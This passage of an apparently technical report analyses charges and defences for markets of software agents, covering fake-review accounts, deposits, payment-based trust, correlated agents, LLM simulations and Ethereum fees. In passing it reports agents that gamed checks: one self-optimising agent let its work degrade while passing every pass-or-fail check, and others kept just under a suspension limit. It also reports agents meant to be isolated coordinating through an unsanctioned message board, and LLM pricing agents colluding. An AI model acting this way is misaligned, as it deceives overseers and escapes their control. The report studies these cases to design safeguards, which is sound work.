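A shared source of money doesn't prove that two reviewers have the same operator, since one company can fund accounts for many unrelated customers. The figure for BNB Smart Chain also rests on only 76 reviewers. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain without a common operator. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

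The registry's only safeguard was to stop an agent's registered owner or authorised operator from rating it, which they could get round by opening a new account. An agent's income could easily cover the cost of doing this. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of raising a typical score above 90.

The figures show that accounts in this market can cost a fraction of a cent and that some operators create them in bulk when they can gain from it. They do not predict how many operators would split their accounts to avoid a Pigouvian charge, because nobody in this market was avoiding one. A platform that gave well-reviewed agents larger allowances would increase the reward for fake reviews.

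### What deposits can and cannot do

A refundable deposit on each account is a common defence. Suppose every account gets ten free requests a day worth 1 cent each, or 10 cents a day. At a 5 per cent rate, a $10 deposit costs an operator only 0.14 cents a day in lost interest, so opening more accounts is still very profitable. The deposit would have to be $730 before the lost interest matched the value of the free requests.

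A smaller deposit can work if the platform confiscates it when it discovers that the account is a split identity. With a $10 deposit and a gain of $0.10 a day from splitting, the operator loses $7 overall if discovery takes 30 days but gains $10 if it takes 200 days. Honest operators also lose interest on their deposits and risk having them confiscated by mistake. An honest operator with a separate account for each of 1,000 agents would have to lock up $10,000.

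Deposits are more useful against operators that abandon an account to escape a bill. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this kind of choice. An agent's reputation brings it future business, but it can cheat, take a one-off gain and start again from a worse position. If starting again sets the agent back only a little, the fear of losing its good reputation may not keep it honest.

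Suppose an account in good standing will bring its operator $200 of future profit, a new account will bring $150, and replacing one with the other costs $1. The operator gains by abandoning the old account whenever it owes more than $51. A $100 deposit raises that threshold to $151. Gatta and colleagues note that a larger deposit can also raise the cost of operating honestly and change how much effort the agent puts into its service. For charges, advance payment is simpler because it leaves the operator no bill to escape.

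### Verifying who owns an account

Verifying identities addresses the problem directly, but it takes time and reduces privacy. Conitzer and Yokoo warned in 2010 that demanding real-world identification would drive users away from most internet services. The usual substitutes are weak. Many users can share one internet address, so a limit on accounts per address has to be high. Tests that distinguish people from programs slow down automatic registration, but a person can still open several accounts by hand, and the tests are unsuitable for a platform whose intended customers are programs.

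An operator may also register several companies and verify each one. This is worthwhile only if an extra identity is worth more than it costs to maintain a company. Ten free requests a day are worth $36.50 a year, which is probably less than that cost. An equal share of a busy server's capacity could be worth far more, so verification protects small allowances better than large ones.

A platform could charge all accounts the same price from the first request, require payment in advance, and verify identity only for operators that want a free allowance. Operators that prefer to keep their identity private could still use the service without the allowance.

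Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or firm instead of each account. They suggest grouping accounts by verified identity or by funding source. Grouping by funding source is cheaper than checking documents, but an operator that knows the rule can fund its accounts from different sources.

### Defences based on payments

Two recent systems rely on the fact that creating accounts is cheap, while paying someone else costs real money. Neither was designed to collect a charge.

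*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates services for AI agents from records of past payments. Suppose buyer A has paid provider P, buyer B has paid both P and Q, and A wants to know whether to trust Q. In the strictest version, the trust that reaches Q along this route cannot exceed the smallest of the three payments. An operator can create 1,000 fake buyers that pay its own service, losing only transaction fees because the money comes back. But those buyers count only if they also pay P, which the operator does not control.

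Ramji and colleagues tested their ratings on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million and simulated attacks on the recommendations to 813 buyers. Attacking the version that best predicted where buyers would go next cost 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard recommendation method that counts the customers two services have in common. The system assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses, and it has no data on new buyers.

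*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites Xiong and colleagues' range of 59.2 to 90.6 per cent as evidence that agents should not rely on reviews when deciding whom to pay. Its system limits how far each agent trusts another and allows a payment only along a chain of agents with enough trust to cover it. The payment uses up that trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good or neutral report restores it, and a bad one removes it permanently.

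Suppose honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to an attacker's accounts. The attacker can create 10,000 more accounts and declare unlimited trust among them, but honest agents still have at most $20 at risk, because every payment to the attacker uses part of the original $20.

An attacker could instead buy from honest agents and file false complaints to destroy trust between them. It first has to pay the honest sellers, and if the longest permitted chain has four links, each dollar it pays can destroy at most $3 of trust among honest agents.

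Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a typical payment this way costs between 4 and 21 cents. That may be reasonable for a $50 job, but the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was 1 cent. The system also depends on a starting group of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and new providers can join only by paying one of them.

A platform can apply the same principle more simply, for example by letting each account owe up to a tenth of what it has already paid. Splitting an account gains the operator nothing, because ten accounts that have each paid a tenth as much get the same total credit. An operator could still pay $100, run up another $10 in charges, default on that $10 and start again, but this would be a discount of only about 9 per cent.

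### How many independent agents there really are

Strategy-proofness in the large requires agents to be independent, and stopping operators from splitting their accounts does not make them so. Copies of one language model may still behave alike, even if they have different owners.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose n agents each send an amount of traffic that varies by the same degree, and any two agents' traffic has a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance for one agent. With m independent agents it would be 1/m times as large. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

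m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number of agents never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between agents, no matter how many join. At a correlation of 0.1, the total for a million agents is as unpredictable, relative to its size, as the total for ten independent agents.

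Suppose 1,000 agents each use a server half the time. If they are independent, the load has a standard deviation of 16 around its average of 500, and it almost never reaches 600. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, the standard deviation is 159. A server that fails above 600 will then fail about a quarter of the time, assuming a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

A platform can estimate the effective number of independent agents from its own records by comparing the variation in load with the variation independent agents would produce. It has to compare similar periods, because otherwise ordinary daily cycles would look like correlation between agents.

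Ownership needs a different calculation, because one operator can deliberately direct its whole fleet. The platform can calculate the effective number of operators by squaring each operator's share of the agents, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. If one operator runs 400 of 1,000 agents and the other 600 have separate owners, the result is about 6, so by this measure the population is as concentrated as one with six equal operators, although it has 601. If the large operator hid its ownership by giving each agent a separate account, the platform would calculate 1,000.

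These numbers are a reason for caution in applying the theorems, but a designer cannot simply substitute them for n, because correlation does not always make it easier for one agent to influence a price. If all the other bidders bid high together or low together, a single bid will seldom decide the result. But an operator that runs the same model as its rivals may be able to predict their bids and submit false reports only in auctions where doing so is profitable.

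### When agents learn to bid low together

Agents with separate owners can also coordinate without a prior agreement. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language-model agents bid for capacity under the Kelly mechanism, which divides the capacity in proportion to the bids. The agents used Google's Gemini Pro and ran in separate sessions, so neither could see the other's instructions or reasoning.

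In the main two-agent example, the whole capacity was worth 2 to each agent. At the selfish equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and gains 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9. Over ten rounds, the agents moved away from the equilibrium and towards the lower bids. In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second cut its bid to 0.2. The first then stayed at 0.1, reasoning that the second would see this and match it.

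Yao and colleagues count only the bidders' gains, so they call the low bids socially optimal. For the platform, the price of the whole capacity would fall from 1 to 0.2 while its value stayed at 2. If the platform could rent the same amount again for 0.8, the rental would correctly look worthwhile at a price of 1 but would look like a loss at 0.2.

The low price can also attract agents that value the capacity less. Suppose a third agent values the whole capacity at only 1. At the selfish equilibrium it stays out, because the price is 1. But if the first two agents keep bidding 0.1, the third does best by bidding about 0.25, which gets it 55 per cent of the capacity. The total value of the capacity then falls from 2 to about 1.45.

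Yao and colleagues gave the agents this strategy, so the experiment does not show that language models discover it unaided. They told the agents that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, they would all get the same capacity for less money. They also told them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from the other side and punish an opponent that took advantage. When told to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the selfish equilibrium. When asked for the highest total over several rounds but given no advice on cooperation, they changed their actions very slowly. But an operator could easily write the cooperative instructions and has a financial reason to do so.

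Larger groups cooperated when each agent could see what every other agent did, but when they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes in which no bidder can gain unless another loses. This suggests that a platform should publish total demand and keep individual bids private. But with only two bidders, each can work out the other's bid by subtracting its own from the total.

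Running agents in separate sessions does not guarantee that they decide independently either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Charges that survive coordination

Coordination can sometimes correct an externality without a toll. Yao and colleagues also tested a game with a form of congestion, in which each unit an agent uses gives it a gain of 15 minus the group's total use. Two selfish agents would use 5 units each, for a combined gain of 50. The language-model agents started there but had cut their use to 3.75 each by the fifth round, which gives the highest possible combined gain, 56.25.

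Cooperation like this may not last. When the researchers made one player suddenly increase its use, the other retaliated at once and returned to 3.75 only after the first had cut back sharply. Agents also became more selfish as the final round approached. When one agent valued each unit much more than the other did, both abruptly went back to acting selfishly. Copies of the same model doing similar work are therefore the most likely to cooperate.

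A platform that added the standard toll while agents were cooperating would charge them for harm they were already taking into account. In this game the toll would be 3.75 a unit, and agents that maximised their joint gain after tolls would use about 2.8 units each. Their combined gain before subtracting tolls would be 52.7. Without the toll, cooperating agents could reach 56.25, while selfish agents would get 50.

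The damage is limited because the platform calculates the toll from actual use. Agents can reduce it only by using less, whereas in an auction they can push the price down and still use all the capacity. A platform that relies on bids can get some of the same protection by setting a minimum price. If renting more capacity costs 0.8, the platform can refuse to sell its existing capacity at a lower rate. Two agents that bid 0.1 each would then each get an eighth of the capacity and gain 0.15. If they bid 0.4 each, they would each get half and gain 0.6, so even perfectly coordinated agents would pay the minimum.

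## Testing the mechanism on simulated and language-model agents

The earlier sections calculate what a charge will do if agents respond as the theory assumes. A platform can check that assumption in a simulation before it bills anyone, but the results can be misleading if the simulated agents cannot change their behaviour or if the simulation counts the charge itself as a loss.

### Steps in a test

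1. Run the agents without a charge until their behaviour settles, and measure the harm directly, including harm to resources that the charge will not cover. Keep separate totals for what the agents gain before charges, the harm to others and the money collected.
2. Write down what the theory predicts, then run the same agents at several levels of the charge, such as zero, half the calculated amount, the full amount and double. Gains minus harm should be highest near the full amount.
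3. Check that agents act differently and don't just pay more. Language models also respond to wording, so include runs in which the instructions mention a charge that nobody collects, and runs in which agents pay a charge that the instructions do not explain.
4. Add agents whose only goal is to pay less for the same work. Let them split accounts, combine requests, switch to uncharged activities and aim just below any threshold. Then compare the harm they cause per cent paid with the harm ordinary agents cause.
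5. Repeat the test with other models, other instructions and other ways of presenting past results. Count each complete run as one observation, because the agents within a run react to one another.

### Agents that cannot respond

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tests taxes, audits and suspensions in a simulation called SWARM. In each interaction, one agent makes a proposal and another accepts or rejects it. The software estimates the probability p that the interaction is beneficial, using signs such as task progress and how often an agent had to redo the work. In the test below, the two parties share an expected surplus of 2p − (1 − p), and the expected harm to others is 2(1 − p). Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions.

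Aiersilan and Savitt varied the share of the harm that each party had to bear and ran the simulation five times at each level with different random seeds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their payoff formulas.

| Share of harm borne by each party | Toxicity | Reported welfare | Times the harm is subtracted | Welfare with harm subtracted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262.1 | 0 | 97 |
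| 0.1 | 0.315 | 229.2 | 0.2 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163.2 | 0.6 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.3 | 1 | 97 |
| 0.7 | 0.315 | 31.4 | 1.4 | 97 |
| 1.0 | 0.315 | −67.5 | 2 | 97 |

Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that making agents bear the harm does not by itself make their interactions safer, and that full charging makes this economy unsustainable. But the agents followed scripts: honest agents did good work and adversarial ones did damage, regardless of the charge. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that a charge is a bookkeeping penalty for such agents. Toxicity would therefore have stayed at 0.315 under any charge.

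Welfare falls because the formulas subtract each party's share of the harm from its own payoff. When both shares are 0, neither payoff includes the harm, although others still suffer it. When both are 1, the formulas subtract the full harm twice.

The reported figures fall by 33 for every 0.1 added to the shares, exactly as the sum of these payoffs would. The size of the total fall also fits. At a toxicity of 0.315, an average interaction has a surplus of 1.055 and does 0.63 of harm. Subtracting that harm twice lowers the total by 330 if there are about 262 interactions. That many interactions would produce a surplus of about 276, close to the total of 262 reported without a charge. Total harm is therefore about 165, so half of the reported fall comes from including harm that the first row omits, and the other half from counting it again.

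The test would have had an effect to measure if agents had been able to refuse proposals. If two agents bear none of the harm, they gain jointly from any interaction with p above 0.33. If each bears half, they gain only when p is above 0.6, which is also where the surplus exceeds the harm to others. If each bears all of it, they refuse anything below 0.71, including some interactions that are worth having. Charging both parties in full can still make sense if each can take separate precautions, because each then pays for all the harm its own carelessness causes. But the second payment is a transfer, so a measure of welfare should not count it as further harm.

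The transaction tax has similar problems. Raising it from 0 to 30 per cent cut reported welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. The tax applied to the payment between the parties, so it gave them no particular reason to avoid harmful interactions. The formulas subtract the tax from payoffs without adding the revenue back, so some of the 64-point drop may be revenue collected rather than welfare lost. Some of the loss is probably real, because a companion test found that a 15 per cent tax reduced the number of interactions. Fewer interactions may also have reduced total harm, but toxicity would not show this because it measures only the average harmfulness of the interactions that remain.

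Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict governance cut welfare by 40 per cent compared with no governance and left toxicity at 0.300. However, the strictly governed population included an adversarial agent and an extra opportunistic one, and its payoffs were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. Toxicity also had little room to fall, because honest agents had an average p of 0.74 and even an entirely honest population would have a toxicity of about 0.26.

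In a companion experiment, the threshold for accepting interactions could adapt. With full charging, toxicity was 34 per cent lower and welfare 137 per cent higher, and this combination outperformed fixed-threshold policies. This supports the idea that a charge works only if agents or rules can respond to it. To separate the effect of the charge from that of the adaptive threshold, the designer would also have to run the adaptive threshold without a charge. The welfare gain may be overstated if this experiment also subtracted harm twice, because each avoided harm would count double.

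### Agents that stay just below a limit

SWARM can also suspend an agent when its recent toxicity exceeds a threshold. A suspension works on scripted agents because it removes them, whereas a charge works only if agents change their behaviour in response. Tests with scripted agents therefore favour limits over charges.

The level of the limit still matters. In one population, a threshold of 0.35 gave a toxicity of 0.30, while the other four levels all gave about 0.33. A threshold of 0.20 suspended so many agents that welfare fell to 38, compared with 147 at the two loosest settings.

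In another scenario, three of the eight agents were "threshold dancers", which adjusted their behaviour to stay just within the limit. This scenario had the highest reported welfare of the seven scenarios Aiersilan and Savitt tested, at 355 compared with 181 for the ungoverned baseline. It also had a toxicity of 0.353 and failed the paper's success criteria in every run.

The welfare figure is high mostly because there were more interactions and the figure leaves out harm. If neither scenario's figure includes harm, subtracting it once from each leaves roughly 89 for the threshold dancers and 82 for the baseline, which had only five agents. It is unclear how close the dancers came to the limit, because the threshold is about 0.35 in the paper's discussion but 0.80 in its list of settings.

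A designer can look for such agents by comparing how many fall just below a limit with how many fall just above it. A much larger number on the permitted side suggests that agents are aiming for the limit. A charge on expected harm would reward them for improving further. With harm valued at 2, an agent that cut its toxicity from 0.34 to 0.10 would save 0.48 per interaction.

Threshold seeking can also develop gradually. In another companion test, an agent that optimised itself over 579 interactions cut its costs by 98 per cent. Its work deteriorated, but it still passed every pass-or-fail check. Measures that tracked the average and spread of quality detected the decline.

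### Language models on a congested network

Language models can respond to incentives, but their response depends on what they see. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a small network for 40 rounds. Two outer routes each had one link that deducted 10 points from each user for every agent using it, and another that always deducted 210. With nine agents on each route, every agent lost 300 points.

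A second version, again an example of Braess's paradox, added a free bridge that let agents use both congestible links and avoid both fixed ones. Selfish agents should all take the bridge, which gives each a travel cost of 360. Goodyear and colleagues tested eight ways of showing past rounds to the agents. The table gives the average number of agents on the bridge. "Regret" is how much better an agent's best route would have been than the one it chose.

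| Information about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, with everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, with own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, with everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, with own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The same model playing the same game could be far from the equilibrium or almost exactly at it, depending on what information it was given. Summaries and information about regret moved agents closer to equilibrium. Information about everyone's choices moved them further away, and some agents followed the crowd onto a route that was about to become congested. Human subjects in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8.

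Better information about regret made agents better at pursuing their own interests. But moving closer to equilibrium did not help the group in this network, because the equilibrium leaves each agent 60 points worse off than the outcome without the bridge.

On the network without the bridge, the overall averages with most formats were close to nine agents per route, as they would be at equilibrium. Crowding in individual rounds did not show up in these averages, as with the oscillating servers in an earlier section. With full transcripts, the emptier route held only about 15 per cent of the agents in an average round, compared with 40 per cent with summaries. A 15–85 split costs an average of 344 points per agent, and a 40–60 split costs 304.

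Other studies show why step 5 matters. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 language-model agents chose between two congestible routes and soon settled into a stable split. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Agent-Based Urban Mobility Simulations* (2026), which simulated up to 1,000 agents, memory of past trips reduced the share of time Gemini agents spent stuck from 13.2 to 11.1 per cent. In some other configurations, the share rose from 9.4 to 14.2 per cent.

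### The missing toll test

There appears to be no published experiment in which language-model agents face a toll equal to marginal external cost on a congested resource. The bridge network would suit such an experiment because its equilibrium can be clearly predicted from theory at each toll level. For small groups of agents, Hill and colleagues give the marginal-cost toll on a link with x users as (x − 1)(l(x) − l(x − 1)), which is 10(x − 1) points on each congestible link here. The table shows the equilibria for 18 agents, with costs that exclude tolls.

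| Toll as a multiple of marginal external cost | Agents on the bridge | Average cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 311 |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 298 |
| 2 | 0 | 300 |

With the correct toll and four agents on the bridge, each bridge user pays 200 points in tolls and each outer user pays 100. Delay and tolls then total 420 on every route, so no agent gains by switching. The average cost is nearly the same under the correct toll and double that toll, so the test should also record how many agents use the bridge.

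A test of the toll would also need an untolled run with each format. When there was no toll and agents saw full transcripts with everyone's choices and payoffs, an average of only 4.7 agents used the bridge. A designer who tested only the toll with that format might see a similar number and conclude that the toll had worked.

The closest existing work is a traffic simulation in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025). One DeepSeek-V3.1 agent represented a group of commuters who earned 25,000 Hong Kong dollars a month. A free road took 45 minutes when empty, and a toll road took 30 minutes and cost 30 dollars. About 69 per cent of commuters chose the toll road.

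Sun and Li then added another toll road that was slower than the first and cost 34 dollars. Only about 2 per cent used it, but the first toll road's share rose to 74 per cent. When the free road took 40 minutes, adding the slower toll road raised the first one's share from 55 to 66 per cent. In the standard theory, adding an option that is worse in every respect does not affect choices among the others. If software agents behave like these simulated commuters, adding an unattractive service tier could change how many of them pay a given charge for another tier.

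Sun and Li kept the tolls at fixed amounts unrelated to marginal external cost and told the model to reason like a person with limited rationality, so their experiment does not show whether a Pigouvian toll works on software agents. When the model decided how far to change its strategy, its choices usually kept swinging for all 50 simulated days. They settled when the model only identified which routes had done well and a separate rule made the adjustments, which became smaller over time.

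*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) includes a Pigouvian tax in a simulation of nine farming households along a river. After 100 years, the poorest household was 246 in debt without the tax and had savings of 4,042 with it. Telling language models to be altruistic did not sustain the community in this way. But in the taxed runs, a program that calculates equilibria chose how much land to irrigate, so the result does not show whether a language model would respond to the tax. The agents in *LLM Economist* (2025) adjust how much they work when tax rates change, but they face an income tax instead of a charge for harm.

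### Charging for harm compared with forbidding it

Research on price-fixing offers more direct evidence that language models respond to payments linked to harm. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive equilibrium price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.93. One version of the instructions told agents to avoid actions that undermined profitability, while the other encouraged bold experiments and stated that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

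The experiment compared three interventions:

- A warning in the instructions said that a regulator was monitoring the market.
- A damages rule subtracted an expected penalty from each agent's profit. The penalty grew as the agent continued to charge more than the competitive price, and as the estimated chance of detection rose.
- A third seller entered the market and chose prices at random around the old competitive level.

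In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The figures are averages over the last 50 rounds, with seven runs for each combination. Garra recalculated the benchmarks to account for the third seller.

| Intervention | Price index, profit-protecting instructions | Price index, experimental instructions | Profit-protecting runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
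| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The damages rule is the closest to a Pigouvian charge, because the payment increases with the overcharge. Garra based it on a model by Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. Agents were shown only their profit after the deduction, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they recognised the penalty, but they still ended up charging close to the competitive price. A charge may therefore work on a language model that isn't given the formula, at least if the model receives many rounds of results.

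The warning alone reduced the index by 0.33, about two-thirds of the reduction under the damages rule. Researchers who announce a toll to the agents could therefore mistake the effect of the announcement for that of the toll itself. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. A platform cannot relieve congestion this way, because an extra agent would add to the load.

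These results are exploratory, as Garra says. Seven runs of one model are too few to rank the warning and the damages rule reliably. Garra's statistical tests compare the two sets of instructions with each other, and seven runs could fail to detect a difference that remains. The damages rule also required the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

A larger study supports the finding that enforcement reduces collusion more than wording does. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran each condition 90 times with six combinations of models, in markets where two firms chose how much of several products to make. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules and 5.6 per cent of runs with public rules that an automated system enforced. A written ban produced no reliable improvement. Enforcement reduced collusion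 both among these agents, which could see the rules and sanctions, and among Garra's, which could not see the penalty formula.

### What small trials cannot show

Most of these experiments involve far fewer agents than a busy platform would have. The routing experiment had 18, the main bidding game in the previous section had two, and the shared energy reserve studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four. Some of the models are also old. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 are well behind the systems operators can now deploy, so a result for either may not apply to current agents.

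Small trials can miss rare behaviour. If one agent in 1,000 finds a way to avoid a charge, a trial with 18 agents has less than a 2 per cent chance of including one, while a platform with 100,000 agents would have about 100 such agents. Even if a mechanism works in all five runs of a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a designer would need about 300 runs without a failure.

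Weak correlation between agents is also hard to detect in a small trial. The table gives the standard deviation of the load as a percentage of the average load, again for agents that each use a server half the time.

| Number of agents | Independent agents | Correlation of 0.01 between agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 24% |
| 200 | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 10% |

With 20 agents, independent and correlated loads look almost the same. With 20,000, the correlated load varies 14 times as much as the independent one, and a server with 10 per cent spare capacity would overload about a sixth of the time. Using one model to represent a whole group, as Sun and Li do, saves money but cannot reveal this problem, because their method assumes that the travellers in the group choose independently.

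If 18 agents share a proportionately smaller server, the trial reproduces the usual level of crowding. But each agent then accounts for more than 5 per cent of the load, so it has more influence over delays and prices than it would on the real platform. If the designer keeps the full-sized server, 18 agents will hardly crowd it, and the trial will not reveal the swings that appear when thousands of agents react together.

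A designer can increase the population in stages, for example from 20 agents to 200 and then 2,000, and check whether the relative variation in load keeps falling as it would for independent agents. At 40 rounds, the last stage needs 80,000 decisions per run, compared with 720 in the routing experiment. To make fewer language-model calls, the designer could fit a simple statistical model to the language models' recorded choices and use it to simulate larger populations. The fitted model has to preserve the correlations between agents, and the designer needs to check it against new language-model runs whenever the charge moves outside the tested range.

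## What happened where software agents already pay

A few markets already charge software for what it does, on a larger scale than any trial of language-model agents. These charges show how programs and their owners respond to prices paid in real money. They do not directly test the Pigouvian formula, because nobody set them equal to marginal external cost.

### Ethereum's self-adjusting fee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger on which anyone can pay to transfer money or run a program. Each transaction uses gas, a measure of its computing work. A new block of transactions joins the ledger every 12 seconds, and every computer that checks the ledger has to repeat the work, so each block has a size limit. Until August 2021, users competed for space in a pay-as-bid auction. A reform known as EIP-1559 then introduced a base fee, a price per unit of gas that is the same for every transaction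 in a block. The fee follows this rule:

new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (gas used − target)/(8 × target))

The largest possible block is twice the target, so the fee can rise or fall by at most 12.5 per cent from one block to the next. The table starts from a fee of 20 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency).

| Gas used in the current block | Base fee in the next block (gwei) |
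|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| Half the target | 18.75 |
| The target | 20 |
| 20% above the target | 20.5 |
| Twice the target | 22.5 |

Ten full blocks in a row would raise the fee to 65 gwei in two minutes. The size limit protects the network while the fee rises, so Ethereum combines a price with a cap. The designers had to choose a target load, but they did not need to know what any transaction was worth.

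Users can add a tip for whoever assembles the block, a role that belonged to "miners" in 2021. The network destroys the base fee itself. Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, proved that this arrangement has three useful properties:

- A miner that cares only about the current block gains nothing by breaking the rules.
- Miners and users gain nothing by making private deals.
- Users do best by bidding honestly, except during a sudden spike in demand.

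Destroying the base fee prevents private deals between miners and senders. Suppose the base fee is 20 gwei and a transaction is worth only 15 to its sender. If miners kept the fee, the sender could pay 20 in public and privately get 10 back from the miner. Both would gain, and the fee would no longer restrain use. Because the network destroys the fee, the miner would have to pay the refund with its own money.

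Spikes are an exception because the fee takes time to adjust. If demand suddenly justifies a fee of 60 gwei instead of 20, the fee takes ten blocks to get there. Until then, demand exceeds block space, so the largest tips win and users are back in a pay-as-bid auction. Roughgarden also describes a version without competing tips, where honest bidding is the best policy even in a spike. In that version, though, users and miners may gain from private deals while the spike lasts.

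*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) points out that the guarantee for miners assumes they are short-sighted. A miner that expects to also produce the next block could leave the current one empty, which cuts the next block's base fee by an eighth, and hope to collect some of the difference in tips. A platform that sets prices by a published rule faces the same risk from any operator large enough to change the load.

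According to *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022), Roughgarden had predicted that no fee mechanism could make transactions much cheaper, but that EIP-1559 should make fees and waiting times less variable. The paper also mentions research on whether the fee is stable, and a proposed alternative that its designers found more stable.

The fee can become unstable. Suppose, for example, that enough transactions arrive every 12 seconds to fill a block to twice the target. Their values are spread evenly between 20 and 21 gwei per unit of gas, and transactions that the fee deters do not come back. The correct fee is 20.5 gwei, and the fee starts at 20.4.

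| Block | Base fee (gwei) | Gas used (share of target) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.40 | 120% |
| 2 | 20.91 | 18% |
| 3 | 18.77 | 200% |
| 4 | 21.11 | 0% |
| 5 | 18.47 | 200% |
| 6 | 20.78 | 43% |
| 7 | 19.31 | 200% |

These swings persist. If values were spread between 0 and 41 gwei instead, the fee would settle at 20.5. In this example, it settles only if the range of values is wider than an eighth of the fee, or about 2.6 gwei. The values people place on their transactions probably differ by more than that, but the values for thousands of copies of one agent doing similar jobs might not.

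Changing the one-eighth in the rule to one twenty-fifth would stop the swings, but the fee would take about 28 blocks to triple instead of ten. Large swings can also push average use up to 6 per cent above the target, because a full block followed by an empty one lowers the fee by 1.6 per cent (1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984).

### Trading bots on cheap networks

Networks called rollups process transactions separately and then post a record to Ethereum. They use a similar base fee but have far more capacity, so an ordinary transaction may cost about a cent. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes what trading bots did with this cheap capacity. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from placing a transaction at the right point in a block.)

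The bots try to buy a token on one exchange and sell it for more on another. These networks keep pending transactions private to stop traders from jumping ahead of users, so a bot can't spot opportunities in advance and keeps submitting transactions blindly. Each transaction checks prices on many exchanges as it runs and trades only if it finds a profit.

Flashbots followed one such bot on a rollup called Base. For each successful trade, the bot made about 350 failed attempts and used about 132 million units of gas, although a simple trade of this kind needs as few as 200,000. One successful trade earned 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. If that trade was typical, the strategy was profitable as long as a failed attempt cost less than about 0.03 cents.

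| Network | Bots' share of gas | Bots' share of fees |
|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet | 57% | 9% |
| Base, February 2025 | 56% | 14% |

On Base, other users paid about eight times as much per unit of gas as the bots did. This is probably partly because fees also cover the cost of posting data to Ethereum, and the bots accounted for only 26 per cent of that data.

Adding capacity did not solve the problem. In November 2024, Base processed 15 million units of gas a second, and the bots used about 3 million of them. Over the next four months, Base added capacity for another 11 million a second, and the bots used almost all of it. Everyone else's use began to grow again only after February 2025, when speculative trading declined.

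The base fee kept total use near a target. But it charges for crowding, and most of the harm here comes from bots racing for the same trades. Suppose two bots compete for a trade worth 12 cents, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the attempts. If the fee is 0.03 cents per attempt, each bot does best by making 100 attempts, for a total of 200. If the fee halves, they make 400 in total. They spend 6 cents in total either way, so the lower fee only adds failed attempts.

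One more attempt reduces the rival's expected winnings by about 0.03 cents when each bot has made 100 attempts, but by 2 cents when each has made only one. A charge for this harm would therefore have to be higher when there are fewer attempts, whereas a congestion fee would be lower. Flashbots proposes to auction the right to make the trade, so that bots compete with bids instead of attempts. The bots would look for opportunities inside secure hardware that lets them see pending transactions but prevents them from exploiting the users who sent them. Flashbots promotes this remedy, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious.

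Other estimates are lower. *Blockspace Under Pressure* found that spam used about a quarter of the gas on Base and on another rollup, Arbitrum, throughout 2025. The estimates cover different periods and may define spam differently. Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked prices at least four times and transferred no tokens, and it acknowledges that a bot could avoid being counted by transferring a token.

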